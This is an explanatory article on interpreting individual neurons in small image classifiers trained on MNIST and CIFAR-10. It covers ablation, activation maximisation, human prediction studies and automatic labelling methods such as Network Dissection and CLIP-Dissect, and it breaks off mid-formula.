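# Explaining what individual neurons do in image networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10

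## Neurons, the two datasets, and what "purpose" can mean

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as the name of the object in it, by passing numbers through successive layers of units called neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from the previous layer into a single number, its activation. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between neurons, known as weights, until the network gets most of a set of labelled examples right. Nobody assigns jobs to the hidden neurons, which are those between input and output, and for nearly two decades researchers have tried to work out what individual ones do in trained networks. Much of that work uses small image classifiers trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs.

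### The two datasets

MNIST contains 70,000 grey-scale images, 28 pixels on a side, each showing one digit from 0 to 9. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, assigns 60,000 to training and 10,000 to testing. The digits come from two collections held by NIST, the US standards agency, one written by Census Bureau employees and the other by high-school students. The employees wrote much more neatly, so LeCun and colleagues included digits from both collections in both sets. No writer appears in both the training set and the test set. The first 5,000 test images are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000, so inspecting a neuron on only the first few hundred shows how it responds to the easier images.

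Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. There are 6,000 images in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each pixel has three colour values, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers. The images are a labelled subset of 80 million tiny images, a much larger collection gathered from the web. The UCI Machine Learning Repository notes that the larger collection's makers have since withdrawn it because pictures from the web can contain sensitive material.

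MNIST is easy to classify. In the error table that LeCun and colleagues published, a classifier with no hidden neurons gets 88% of the test digits right, and a plain network with 300 hidden neurons gets about 95%. The hidden neurons of an MNIST network can therefore add only about twelve points of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Krizhevsky's baseline convolutional network still had an error rate of 18%, or 11% when its training included altered copies of the images.

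Researchers try out methods on such networks partly because they are small enough to train many times. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, trained every MNIST configuration 50 times and every CIFAR-10 configuration 35 times from different random starting weights, which makes it possible to tell consistent patterns from quirks of a single network. They were not aiming for record accuracy and left out techniques, such as altering the training images, that might have confounded their measurements. In a small network, researchers can also test every neuron. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, built an MNIST network with just 20 neurons in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second. It still classified 94.64% of the test digits correctly, and removing each hidden neuron in turn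 takes only 30 runs. A person can also look at a digit and judge whether an explanation is sensible. However, a fully connected network trained on neatly centred digits is very different from a modern photograph classifier, so success on the first is only weak evidence that a method will work on the second.

### From pixels to a neuron's output

In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every output of the layer before. Neuron $j$ computes

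$$t_j = \sigma\Big(b_j + \sum_p w_{p,j}\, x_p\Big)$$

where the $x_p$ are the incoming numbers, $w_{p,j}$ is the weight on each, $b_j$ is a constant called the bias, and $\sigma$ is a fixed function that bends the result. The usual choice for $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Amjad and colleagues' MNIST network has 784 inputs, one per pixel, then two hidden layers of 100 neurons and an output layer of ten, which makes 89,400 weights. The last layer produces one score per digit and the network answers with the highest. A neuron in the first hidden layer has one weight per pixel, so its weights themselves form a 28-by-28 picture, positive where ink raises its output and negative where ink lowers it.

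A convolutional layer works with small filters. A filter is a little grid of weights, and the layer applies the same grid at every position in the image:

$$a(u,v) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{i,j,c} w_{i,j,c}\; x_{u+i,\,v+j,\,c}\Big)$$

Here $(u,v)$ is the position, $i$ and $j$ run over the filter's window, and $c$ runs over the three colours, or over the outputs of the previous layer's filters. The resulting grid of outputs is called a channel. On a CIFAR-10 image, a 3-by-3 filter has 27 weights and a bias, and it produces 900 outputs if the window stays inside the picture. Since all 900 come from the same weights, researchers usually treat the whole channel as one neuron and reduce the grid to one number, either its maximum or its average. The maximum shows whether a pattern occurs anywhere in the picture and the average shows how much of the picture it fills, so the two can rank images quite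 differently. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as a neuron, a channel, or any other single number computed from the input.

Recurrent networks take their input in steps. To classify an MNIST digit, such a network can receive the image one row at a time, from top to bottom, as a sequence of 28 rows of 28 pixels. Between rows it keeps a hidden state, the list of its neurons' current activations. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Minimal Gated Unit for Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the simplest version as

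$$h_t = \tanh\big(W[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b\big)$$

where $x_t$ holds the pixels of row $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state after the previous row, the square brackets join the two lists into one, and $\tanh$ squeezes each result to between −1 and 1. The same weights $W$ apply at every row. With 100 neurons that comes to 12,900 weights and biases. After the last row, an ordinary fully connected layer turns the final hidden state into ten scores. Zhou and colleagues' own MNIST experiments used this row-by-row layout with gated units, a more elaborate design. Le, Jaitly and Hinton (2015), in *A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified Linear Units*, made the task far harder by feeding in one pixel at a time, 784 steps in all. The standard simple networks failed at it. A ReLU network whose weights at the start of training merely copied the old hidden state forward reached 3% error.

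A recurrent neuron that reads an MNIST image one row at a time has 28 activations per image, while a fully connected neuron has one. It may respond to one thing at row 5 and to something else at row 25, so any account of its purpose has to include the time step.

### Three things "for" can mean

"This neuron is for 4s" can be any of three claims.

- 4s activate it: its output is higher on 4s than on other digits.
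- It carries information about 4s: somebody who knew only its output could make a better guess at whether the image shows a 4.
- The network needs it for 4s: without the neuron, the network classifies 4s less accurately.

The word "representation" is similarly ambiguous. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguishes internal states that carry information about something, states that hold it in a form the rest of the system could use, and states that the system does use, in the sense that they have effects downstream. It treats none as better than the others, since each suits a different kind of inquiry. Any statistical dependence counts as carrying information, so a neuron that goes quiet on 4s and fires on everything else carries as much information about 4s as one that fires only on 4s.

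A hypothetical neuron shows how much the three claims can differ. It sits in the last hidden layer of a fully connected MNIST network, so it feeds directly into the ten digit scores. It outputs about 6 on 4s and 9s, and 1 to 3 on the other digits. Its outgoing weights are +0.5 to each of the scores for 4 and 9, −1.5 to the score for 2, and zero to the rest. Suppose switching it off changes test accuracy as follows.

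| Digit shown | Neuron's average output | Accuracy with the neuron | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 95% | 94% |
| 9 | 6 | 94% | 93% |
| 7 | 2 | 95% | 58% |
| 2 | 2 | 94% | 96% |
| the other six | 2 | 95% | 95% |

Judged by the images that activate it most, this is a neuron for 4s and 9s. None of those images is a 7.

Its output gives narrower information than that suggests. Suppose we learn only whether the output is above 4. If all ten digits are equally common, naming the digit takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits, and this fact supplies 0.72 of them. It tells us whether the digit belongs to the pair, but it doesn't help distinguish a 4 from a 9, and a low output only raises the chance of a 7 from 10% to 12.5%.

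Yet 7s are what the network needs it for. On a typical 7, say, the score for 7 is 10 and the score for 2 is 8. The neuron's output of 2, times its weight of −1.5, is holding the score for 2 down by 3 points. Switch the neuron off and that score rises to 11, and the network answers "2". On a typical 4 the score for 4 is 18 and the score for 2 is −3. Without the neuron they become 15 and 6, and the 4 still wins easily. The score for 9 drops by the same 3 points as the score for 4, so the contest between those two does not move either. In Baker and colleagues' terms the network does use the neuron on 4s, because its output shifts several scores. It just has plenty of other evidence. (The small gain on 2s has the same cause: the neuron was holding down the correct answer.)

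A gallery of high-scoring images would not reveal that −1.5. Finding it takes either a removal experiment or a look at the outgoing weights. *Zoom In* (2020), by OpenAI researchers, takes the second approach and looks for algorithms in the connections between neurons. The example is not very far-fetched. In the thirty-neuron MNIST network, Meyes and colleagues found one neuron whose removal lowered accuracy by more than 80 percentage points on each of 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s, and another whose removal improved accuracy on 5s but lowered it overall.

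### Polysemantic neurons and the trouble with class names

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes a neuron that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which have no known common feature. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature across several neurons.

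A neuron that responds to two classes is not necessarily polysemantic. A handwritten 4 and a handwritten 9 both tend to have an upright stroke on the right, joined to something at the upper left. If the invented neuron responds to that arrangement, it responds to a single feature that both classes share. If instead some of its incoming weights pick out the open angle of a 4, others pick out the closed loop of a 9, and the shared stroke contributes nothing, it is polysemantic. The highest-scoring images would be the same 4s and 9s in both cases. An image of the shared stroke and joint alone would distinguish the two cases, because it should excite the neuron in the first and barely affect it in the second.

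Class names therefore describe hidden neurons poorly, because they name the network's answers, while hidden neurons represent intermediate features. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* that neurons close to the input mostly respond to visual features such as colour and texture. Consistent with this, Amjad and colleagues found that in their fully connected MNIST networks, single neurons in the second hidden layer held more information about the digit than single neurons in the first, where the class shows up only in several neurons taken together. The trend was much fainter on CIFAR-10. The neuron that mattered for 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s also seems poorly described by class names. Meyes and colleagues suggest that it represents features shared across classes, and a natural guess is a long downstroke. Likewise, a CIFAR-10 neuron that responded to blue in the upper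 half of a picture would presumably be labelled "airplane, ship, bird", which doesn't mention blue.

A better scoring method does not fix a poor set of candidate labels. If the invented neuron counts as active when its output exceeds 4, every 4 activates it, but only half of the images that activate it are 4s. The label "digit" fits every image that activates the neuron, but only a fifth of digits activate it. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the common practice of checking a label against only the top images would give "digit" a perfect score. They prefer scores that also penalise labels that are too broad, such as the overlap between the active images and the labelled ones divided by their union. On that score "digit" gets 0.2, "4" gets 0.5 and "4 or 9" gets 1. But "4 or 9" would get 1 whether the neuron responds to one stroke that both digits share or to two unrelated shapes.

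### What counts as a test

Oikarinen and colleagues require a neuron's label to be checked on different images from those used to choose it, because a description fitted to one set of images may fit only that set. This check is more meaningful than usual on MNIST, because different people wrote the training and test digits.

A claim also needs a baseline, which is the result chance alone would produce. If a neuron ranked images at random and the ten classes were equally common, its top ten images would still include three or more from a single class about 60% of the time. In a hidden layer of 100 such neurons, about 60 would seem to have a mild preference. Removal experiments also need a baseline, which comes from removing randomly chosen neurons. Amjad and colleagues found that removing the neurons with the least information about the digit, across a whole MNIST network, did more harm than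 removing neurons at random. This is the opposite of what one would expect, and it would have gone unnoticed without the random runs.

Another method is intervention, which means changing something on purpose and observing the effect. Researchers can change the neuron, usually by fixing its output at zero (called ablation), or they can change the input. Ji and colleagues change the input by giving a proposed label to an image generator and checking whether the new pictures activate the neuron. For one neuron in ResNet-18, a much larger convolutional network, the images that activated it most strongly had suggested two labels, "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". Generated pictures of the first activated the neuron 98% of the time, and pictures of the second 26%. They also warn that some neurons have no well-defined function, so a decent test must allow for that result.

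Testing a neuron on new images can only support a claim about what activates it. Showing that its output carries information about the class requires using that output to predict the class of new images more accurately than is possible without it. Showing that the network needs the neuron requires removing it and measuring the effect on each class separately.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, criticize much work on single neurons for falling well short of this. They object in particular to the assumption that a neuron is responsible for a distinct part of the task, and they show how to make a hypothesis more testable in stages. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of the network" cannot be tested because "foundation" has no definite meaning. "Selective neurons should exist" is testable, but finding some shows little. A strong version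 predicts that removing a neuron selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective it is. It also includes the competing hypothesis that the network relies on features spread over many neurons, in which case zeroing the right combination of neurons should lower accuracy more than zeroing any single one.

By that standard, if the network needs the invented neuron for 4s, switching it off should lower accuracy on 4s more than switching off a random neuron from the same layer does, and more than it lowers accuracy on other digits. The second prediction fails, because switching the neuron off lowers accuracy by one point on 4s and by 37 points on 7s.

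## Picturing the input a neuron prefers

The input a neuron "prefers" is the one that gives it the highest output. Researchers draw that input in the hope of recognising something in it. The drawing is evidence about what activates the neuron, but it can't show whether the network needs the neuron. For the invented neuron that kept 7s from being misclassified as 2s, the drawing would probably show some part of a 4 or a 9.

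### The weights as an image

In the first hidden layer of a fully connected MNIST network, a researcher can read the preferred input straight off the neuron's weights, drawn as a 28-by-28 image with white for positive weights, black for negative and grey for zero. Before the function $\sigma$ bends it, the neuron's output is $b + w\cdot x$, where $w\cdot x$ is the sum of every weight times its pixel. Now compare only inputs of the same overall size, measured by the norm $\|x\|$, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. If that size is $\rho$, the output is highest when the input has the same pattern as the weights:

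$$x^* = \rho\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

The weight image is therefore the preferred input, up to a change in contrast. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues note in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) that such images often look like stroke detectors in networks trained on digits, and like edge detectors in networks trained on patches of photographs. The corners of an MNIST weight image usually mean nothing, because the digits sit in the middle of the frame. The corner pixels are blank in every training image, so ordinary training leaves their weights at their random starting values.

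This doesn't work for second-layer neurons. In Amjad and colleagues' MNIST network, each second-layer neuron has 100 weights, one for each first-layer neuron. The order of the first-layer neurons is arbitrary, so a 10-by-10 image of those weights would look like noise. In 2008, Lee, Ekanadham and Ng published a method that avoids this problem. They multiplied each first-layer neuron's weight image by the second-layer neuron's weight on that neuron, then added up the results, keeping only the strongest connections.

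That sum leaves out $\sigma$, which can matter a great deal. Suppose a second-layer neuron has a weight of 1 on each of two ReLU neurons whose weight images are opposites, $a$ and $-a$, with all biases zero. The two images cancel and the picture is blank grey. But the neuron computes $|a\cdot x|$, so it responds equally strongly to $a$ and $-a$.

### Activation maximisation

One alternative is to look through the dataset for the images that activate the neuron most. Erhan and colleagues saw two problems with this. Nobody knows how many images to keep or how to combine them, and it is hard to tell by inspection which part of an image matters. They proposed to search over all possible images, including ones that nobody ever drew:

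$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the neuron's weighted sum plus its bias, before $\sigma$. Without the limit on the norm, doubling the contrast of a first-layer neuron's weight image would double $w\cdot x$, and the search would never end. The procedure for an MNIST neuron is as follows.

1. Fill a 28-by-28 grid with random values between 0 and 1.
2. Pass it through the network and compute the gradient, a list of 784 numbers that gives, for each pixel, how fast $h$ would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter.
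3. Move every pixel a little in that direction: $x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\partial h/\partial x$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The network's weights stay fixed.
4. Rescale the image so that its norm equals the average norm of a real digit.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation barely rises any more.

For a second-layer neuron with weight $v_k$ on first-layer neuron $k$, the gradient is

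$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x} = \sum_k v_k\,\sigma'(s_k)\,w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the weight image of neuron $k$, $s_k$ is its weighted sum plus bias, and $\sigma'$ is the slope of $\sigma$ at that point. With ReLU the slope is 1 for neurons that are currently active and 0 for the rest. Each step therefore adds to the picture the weight images of the active first-layer neurons, in proportion to $v_k$. As the picture changes, neurons switch on and off and the mixture changes with them. Lee and colleagues' sum is roughly what comes out if every neuron stays on throughout.

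In the example with the blank picture, the search does find a picture, but which one depends on where it starts. It reaches $a$ from a random grid $x$ with $a\cdot x$ above zero, and $-a$ if $a\cdot x$ is below zero. Erhan and colleagues therefore ran the search from nine random starts per neuron and kept the picture with the highest activation.

### The pictures from the 2009 digit networks

Erhan and colleagues trained two fully connected networks, each with three hidden layers, on 2.5 million distorted versions of MNIST digits. One was a deep belief network, which learns to generate images like the training digits. The other was a stacked denoising autoencoder, which learns to restore digits after random pixels have turned black or white. Neither network had been trained with labels when the team made the pictures, so calling a neuron "for" something here can only mean that the thing activates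 it. They report that the search for a neuron's preferred input behaved similarly after training with labels.

The pictures grew more complicated with depth. Those for first-layer neurons were images of the neurons' weights, and by the third layer some resembled what Erhan and colleagues call "pseudo-digits". Feucht and Bau's claim in their teaching notes *Neuron Interpretation* (2024) that late neurons respond to "entire digits" is too strong, because only some of the pictures looked like digits, and a digit-like picture does not establish that real digits of that kind activate the neuron.

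The stability of the pictures surprised Erhan and colleagues. A third-layer neuron's activation can in principle have many separate peaks, yet most of the nine starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar maximum activations. They also fed each neuron's picture to the other neurons in its layer, and the neuron it came from mostly responded most strongly. So the search was reliable and the pictures were fairly specific, but this doesn't show that the pictures describe how neurons respond to real digits. Erhan and colleagues let pixel values stray outside the range of the data because keeping them between 0 and 1 gave worse pictures, so some of these preferred inputs contain pixel values that no scanned digit could have.

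Erhan and colleagues compared the optimised pictures with samples from the deep belief network, which they generated by fixing one second-layer neuron at 1. The averaged samples almost always looked like a digit, or two digits on top of each other, while the optimised pictures looked more like parts of digits. Erhan and colleagues suggest that parts may describe a single neuron better, because all the other neurons also help to shape a generated digit.

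On patches of photographs 12 pixels wide, different starting points still led to matching results, but on patches 20 pixels wide they did not. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked only because digits and tiny patches are so simple.

### Photographs 32 pixels wide

CIFAR-10 images are larger than those patches and have three colour channels, but the networks that classify them are convolutional, so a neuron in the early layers can respond to only part of the image. A common design has pairs of 3-by-3 layers and halves the resolution after each pair. In this design, one output of a second-layer channel depends on a 5-by-5 patch of the image. The patch grows to 14 by 14 in the fourth layer and 32 by 32, the size of the whole image, in the sixth. Pictures of the early and middle layers can therefore show edges, colours and textures, but are unlikely to show a whole animal.

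There is little direct evidence about which inputs neurons prefer in MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) sent random noise through small convolutional networks for both datasets to estimate what their filters respond to. It found structure such as oriented edges on both datasets, much like the results of other visualisation methods. The CIFAR-10 network had to use tanh instead of ReLU, because some filters were dead with ReLU, and a filter that never responds has no preferred input to draw.

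For deeper layers the main difficulty is noise. When the only constraint is a limit on size, the search tends to produce fine speckle that activates the neuron strongly but means nothing to a person. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) treats plain pixel-by-pixel pictures as interpretable only for small models, and uses them for six-layer convolutional networks on MNIST. For VGG networks, a deeper design, on CIFAR-10, the search instead adjusts the strengths of the wave patterns, from broad to very fine, that add up to the image. The paper looks only at output neurons, whose meaning is known in advance, so its pictures don't show what the hidden neurons of a CIFAR-10 network do.

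Other researchers add a penalty or a disturbance to the search. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the simplest case, for an output neuron:

$$\max_x\; \log p(\text{class}\mid x) - \lambda\|x\|^2$$

The penalty, whose strength is $\lambda$, favours faint images, so the results are mostly grey with a few edges and colours in strategic places. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) lists several other constraints, including blurring the picture and shifting it at random between steps so that only patterns that survive the shift remain. Blurring and shifting work better on large photographs than on small ones. A 4-pixel shift moves a CIFAR-10 image by an eighth of its width, but a 224-pixel photograph by less than a fiftieth. At 32 pixels, a blur strong enough to remove speckle also removes much of an animal's outline. Each of these methods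 also adds some of the researcher's idea of a natural image to the picture.

### Can people predict a neuron from its picture?

Erhan and colleagues had judged their pictures by eye because they lacked an objective measure. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) supplied one by testing whether a picture helps people predict what a neuron will respond to. They used Inception V1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Participants saw some images that activated one channel very strongly and others that activated it very weakly. Then they had to pick which of two new photographs activated it strongly.

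Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants were right 82% of the time with optimised pictures, made by a widely used method that Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2017. With real photographs they were right 92% of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. With only one reference image, the scores were 65% for optimised pictures and 73% for photographs. The first experiment had only ten participants, but a second with 23 found a wider gap, 72% against 91%. Experts did no better than lay people. Channels that Olah and colleagues had picked for their clear pictures, together with a few that Borowski and colleagues added for layers missing from that selection, were not significantly easier than random ones.

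The obvious objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage, because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues answer that people want to understand how neurons respond to natural images. This seems right for claims that 4s or dogs activate a neuron, but it is less convincing for claims about which part of the image is responsible, where optimised pictures should be most useful. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the usual argument that optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. If a neuron responds to dogs' eyes, the photographs that activate it most will show whole dogs, whereas an optimised picture should show only eyes.

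*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this argument directly. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. Participants had to say which copy still activated the channel more. Those who saw no reference images got 60% right, probably because the covered part is often the main object. Optimised pictures raised this to about 68%, while real photographs, blurred photographs and a mixture of real and optimised images gave 66% or 67%. So optimised pictures helped people judge what caused the activation, but ordinary photographs helped about as much.

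The advantage of real photographs extends beyond Inception V1. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses on nine networks, and photographs beat optimised pictures for all of them. They also ran a harder test on two of the networks. In the easy version, the two test photographs were the ones that activated the neuron most and least in the whole dataset. When they took the strongly activating photograph from the 99th percentile instead, accuracy with optimised pictures fell close to chance. On the CIFAR-10 test set, the 99th percentile would be roughly the hundredth-strongest image out of 10,000, which is still a strong response. Optimised pictures seem to explain a neuron's very strongest responses but little about weaker ones.

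In May 2026 Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues reported in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that scores on this kind of test are inflated. They replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each neuron's ranking, which give almost no information about it, and kept the weakly activating ones. People should have done no better than guessing, but they got 60.0% right on one network and 53.6% on another, apparently by working out what the neuron does not respond to. The 82% for optimised pictures therefore overstates how well people understood the channels. However, this doesn't explain the gap between photographs and optimised pictures. In Borowski and colleagues' second experiment, photographs also did better when participants saw no weakly activating images, which made it much harder to answer by elimination.

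All these studies used ImageNet networks, and the comparison could give a different result on MNIST. The nine photographs that most activate a dog's-eye neuron might show different breeds and backgrounds, which makes it easier to see what they share. Nine 4s and 9s share so many strokes that it is hard to tell which one the neuron responds to. An optimised picture might work better there, but that is a guess.

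### What a maximum leaves out

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network processes an optimised picture in the same way as a photograph. They made pictures for the output neurons of Inception V1, each of which stands for a known class. They then compared the activations that these pictures and real photographs produced in each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In those earlier layers, a picture for the cat neuron produced activations no more like those of a cat photograph than a photograph of a pizza would.

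This suggests that the picture activates the cat neuron through a different path in the network than photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues accept that some difference in the lowest layers is harmless, since a drawing of a cat needn't have the texture of a photograph, but they expected the layers that respond to object parts to respond similarly to both. They tested one network and one way of making pictures. On a small network, it would take little compute to make the picture for the output neuron "4" and check whether it activates the same hidden neurons as real 4s.

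They also proved a result about images whose pixels all lie between 0 and 1. For neural networks in general, knowing a neuron's highest and lowest outputs and the images that produce them is not enough to reliably tell whether its output for a new image will be nearer the highest or the lowest. For example, with two pixels, suppose one neuron computes $3x_1 + 4x_2$ and another computes $6x_1 + x_2$. Both have their highest output, 7, at $(1,1)$ and their lowest, 0, at $(0,0)$. On the input $(1,0)$ they give 3 and 6, on opposite sides of the midpoint.

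Erhan and colleagues' limit on the norm avoids the problem in this example. Among inputs of norm 1, the two neurons have different preferred inputs, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and roughly $(0.99, 0.16)$. For a first-layer neuron before $\sigma$, the preferred input under that limit and the highest and lowest outputs determine every weight and the bias. Nothing similar holds for deeper neurons. But the proof concerns the worst case, and the pictures may be much more informative about real neurons. People using the pictures scored well above chance, at least on extreme images.

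Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised pictures to form hypotheses about a neuron, not to confirm them, and always looking at real examples too. Networks from untrusted sources are a separate worry, since both Geirhos's group and Bareeva and colleagues showed that someone who controls a network can change what its optimised pictures show with little loss of accuracy.

### Better pictures

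Defenders of the method reply that much of the trouble comes from how researchers have made the pictures. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, compared optimised pictures from a modern network with photographs and found that the optimised pictures had far more fine detail. They did not see this extra detail in older networks such as LeNet and VGG, so it may be less of a problem for small digit classifiers.

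Their method, MACO, again treats an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over real photographs and adjusts only the phases, which matter more for human recognition. Every picture then has a natural amount of fine detail, and no penalty needs tuning. In a test with covered-up photographs and 174 participants, people who saw MACO pictures predicted output neurons significantly better than people who saw pictures made by the 2017 method. Seeing the 2017 pictures was not significantly better than seeing none.

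This is an improvement, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result, because Fel and colleagues did not include real photographs as a comparison. They also warn that realistic pictures are not necessarily good explanations. A network may rely on something unnatural, and a method restricted to natural-looking images could hide it. In their measurements, removing MACO's random cropping and noise more than doubled the target neuron's activation but made the pictures less realistic.

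Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, go further by matching real images instead of maximising the activation. For a hidden neuron, they collect the patches of real images that activate it most, then adjust a picture until the activations it produces in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of the patches. This discourages repetitive patterns, and they report that participants in a user study found the results easier to understand than those of earlier methods. However, the picture can also include things that accompany the feature in real images. If a neuron responds to birds' beaks and most of the birds stand on grass, the picture may include grass. To limit this, they weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the neuron under study.

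The newest methods use an image generator to draw the preferred input. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes two from 2025 that search for a text prompt, or a numerical stand-in for one, whose generated images activate the neuron. It presents them as a response to the bias that hand-made penalties can introduce. But a generator also introduces bias, and Fel and colleagues object that nobody can then separate the network's contribution from the generator's. On MNIST, a generator that has only learned to draw digits would show a whole 1 or 7 for a neuron that responds to a short downstroke. Erhan and colleagues' generated samples had already tended to do this.

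According to the same work, searching a dataset for real examples takes a lot of computation and may miss informative images. The computation hardly matters for MNIST or CIFAR-10, because a small network can process every image quickly. Missing informative images could matter more, since MNIST consists of whole digits and contains few isolated strokes.

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with a test that is harder to pass by elimination. Participants see an optimised picture, nine real photographs and maps of where each one activates the feature. Then they either click on the place in a new photograph where they expect a response, or describe the feature in their own words. The features were mixtures of neurons in vision transformers, a newer kind of network, so the scores are not direct evidence about single neurons in digit classifiers. But participants were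 most confident in their descriptions of features from a network called DINOv2 and worst at locating those same features, which is a reason for caution when judging a neuron by how clear its picture looks.

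## Attaching words to a neuron

A person looking at a picture of a neuron's preferred input still has to put it into words. Automatic labelling methods instead run a set of images, called the probe set, through the network, record how strongly a neuron responds to each one, and choose from a list the word that best fits the pattern of responses. Like the pictures, these labels describe only what activates the neuron.

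### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treated each channel as if it outlined one thing in a photograph. For comparison, they assembled Broden, a collection of images labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, with more than a thousand concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours.

1. Run every Broden image through the network and keep the channel's grid of outputs for each.
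2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these outputs exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the labelled image, filling in values between neighbouring outputs, and mark the pixels at or above the threshold. Call the marked region $M(x)$.
4. For each concept $c$, compare the marked regions with the regions $L_c(x)$ that carry the concept's label:

$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{\sum_x |M(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

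5. Label the channel with the highest-scoring concept, provided that its score is above 0.04.

IoU stands for intersection over union. Suppose someone has outlined the object parts in three CIFAR-10 images, and we want to know whether the label "wheel" fits a channel.

| Image | Active pixels | Wheel pixels | Pixels in both | Pixels in either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| truck | 60 | 100 | 40 | 120 |
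| automobile | 50 | 80 | 30 | 100 |
| frog | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| all three | 150 | 180 | 70 | 260 |

The score is 70/260, or 0.27. Without the frog it would be 70/220, or 0.32, so responding to things other than wheels lowers the channel's score.

The 0.5% threshold keeps scores low, so a cut-off of 0.04 is less lenient than it looks. If wheels covered 5% of all pixels, a channel that was active only on wheels could mark at most a tenth of the wheel pixels, and its score could not exceed 0.1. No channel can score 0.04 on a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed how many channels got a label but not how the networks ranked.

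Bau and colleagues checked the labels with human raters, using AlexNet, an older convolutional network, trained on photographs of places. Among the channels that people could describe consistently, raters accepted the automatic label for 71% in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first. For labels written by people, the figures were 91% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attributed the weak result in the first layer to Broden, which had too few colours and textures to describe the channels there. The method may also work poorly on small digit classifiers, where many neurons respond to strokes and edges.

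They also tested whether single channels are worth labelling by replacing the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that the next layer could undo exactly. The mixtures hold the same information, so a network could classify equally well with them, but they matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. In this network, individual channels match human concepts much better than random mixtures do.

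*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) gives a less favorable assessment, noting that only about a quarter of the concepts match any channel. It also argues that a match doesn't establish that the network uses the channel to represent that concept when making decisions.

### CLIP-Dissect

Outlining objects by hand takes a lot of work, and the list of concepts includes only those that someone has labelled. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids both problems by using CLIP, a model trained on a huge number of images and their captions. CLIP turns any image or text into a list of numbers, and an image and a text that belong together get similar lists. The probe set therefore needs no labels, and the concepts can be any words. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words.

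1. For every probe image $i$ and every word $j$, multiply the two lists together, entry by entry, and add up the results. This gives a table $P_{ij}$ of how well each word fits each image.
2. Run the same images through the network under study and record the neuron's activation on each. For a channel, take the average over its grid.
3. Compare the neuron's activations with each word's column of the table, and choose the word that matches best.

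The result depends heavily on how step 3 measures a match. On the output neurons of ResNet-50, a large network trained on ImageNet, the right answer is known, because each neuron stands for one class. The obvious measure, cosine similarity, picked the correct class name for 15.9% of them. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. Their preferred measure got 95.0% right. In its simplest form it scores a word $t$ for neuron $k$ as

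$$\log p(t\mid B_k) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

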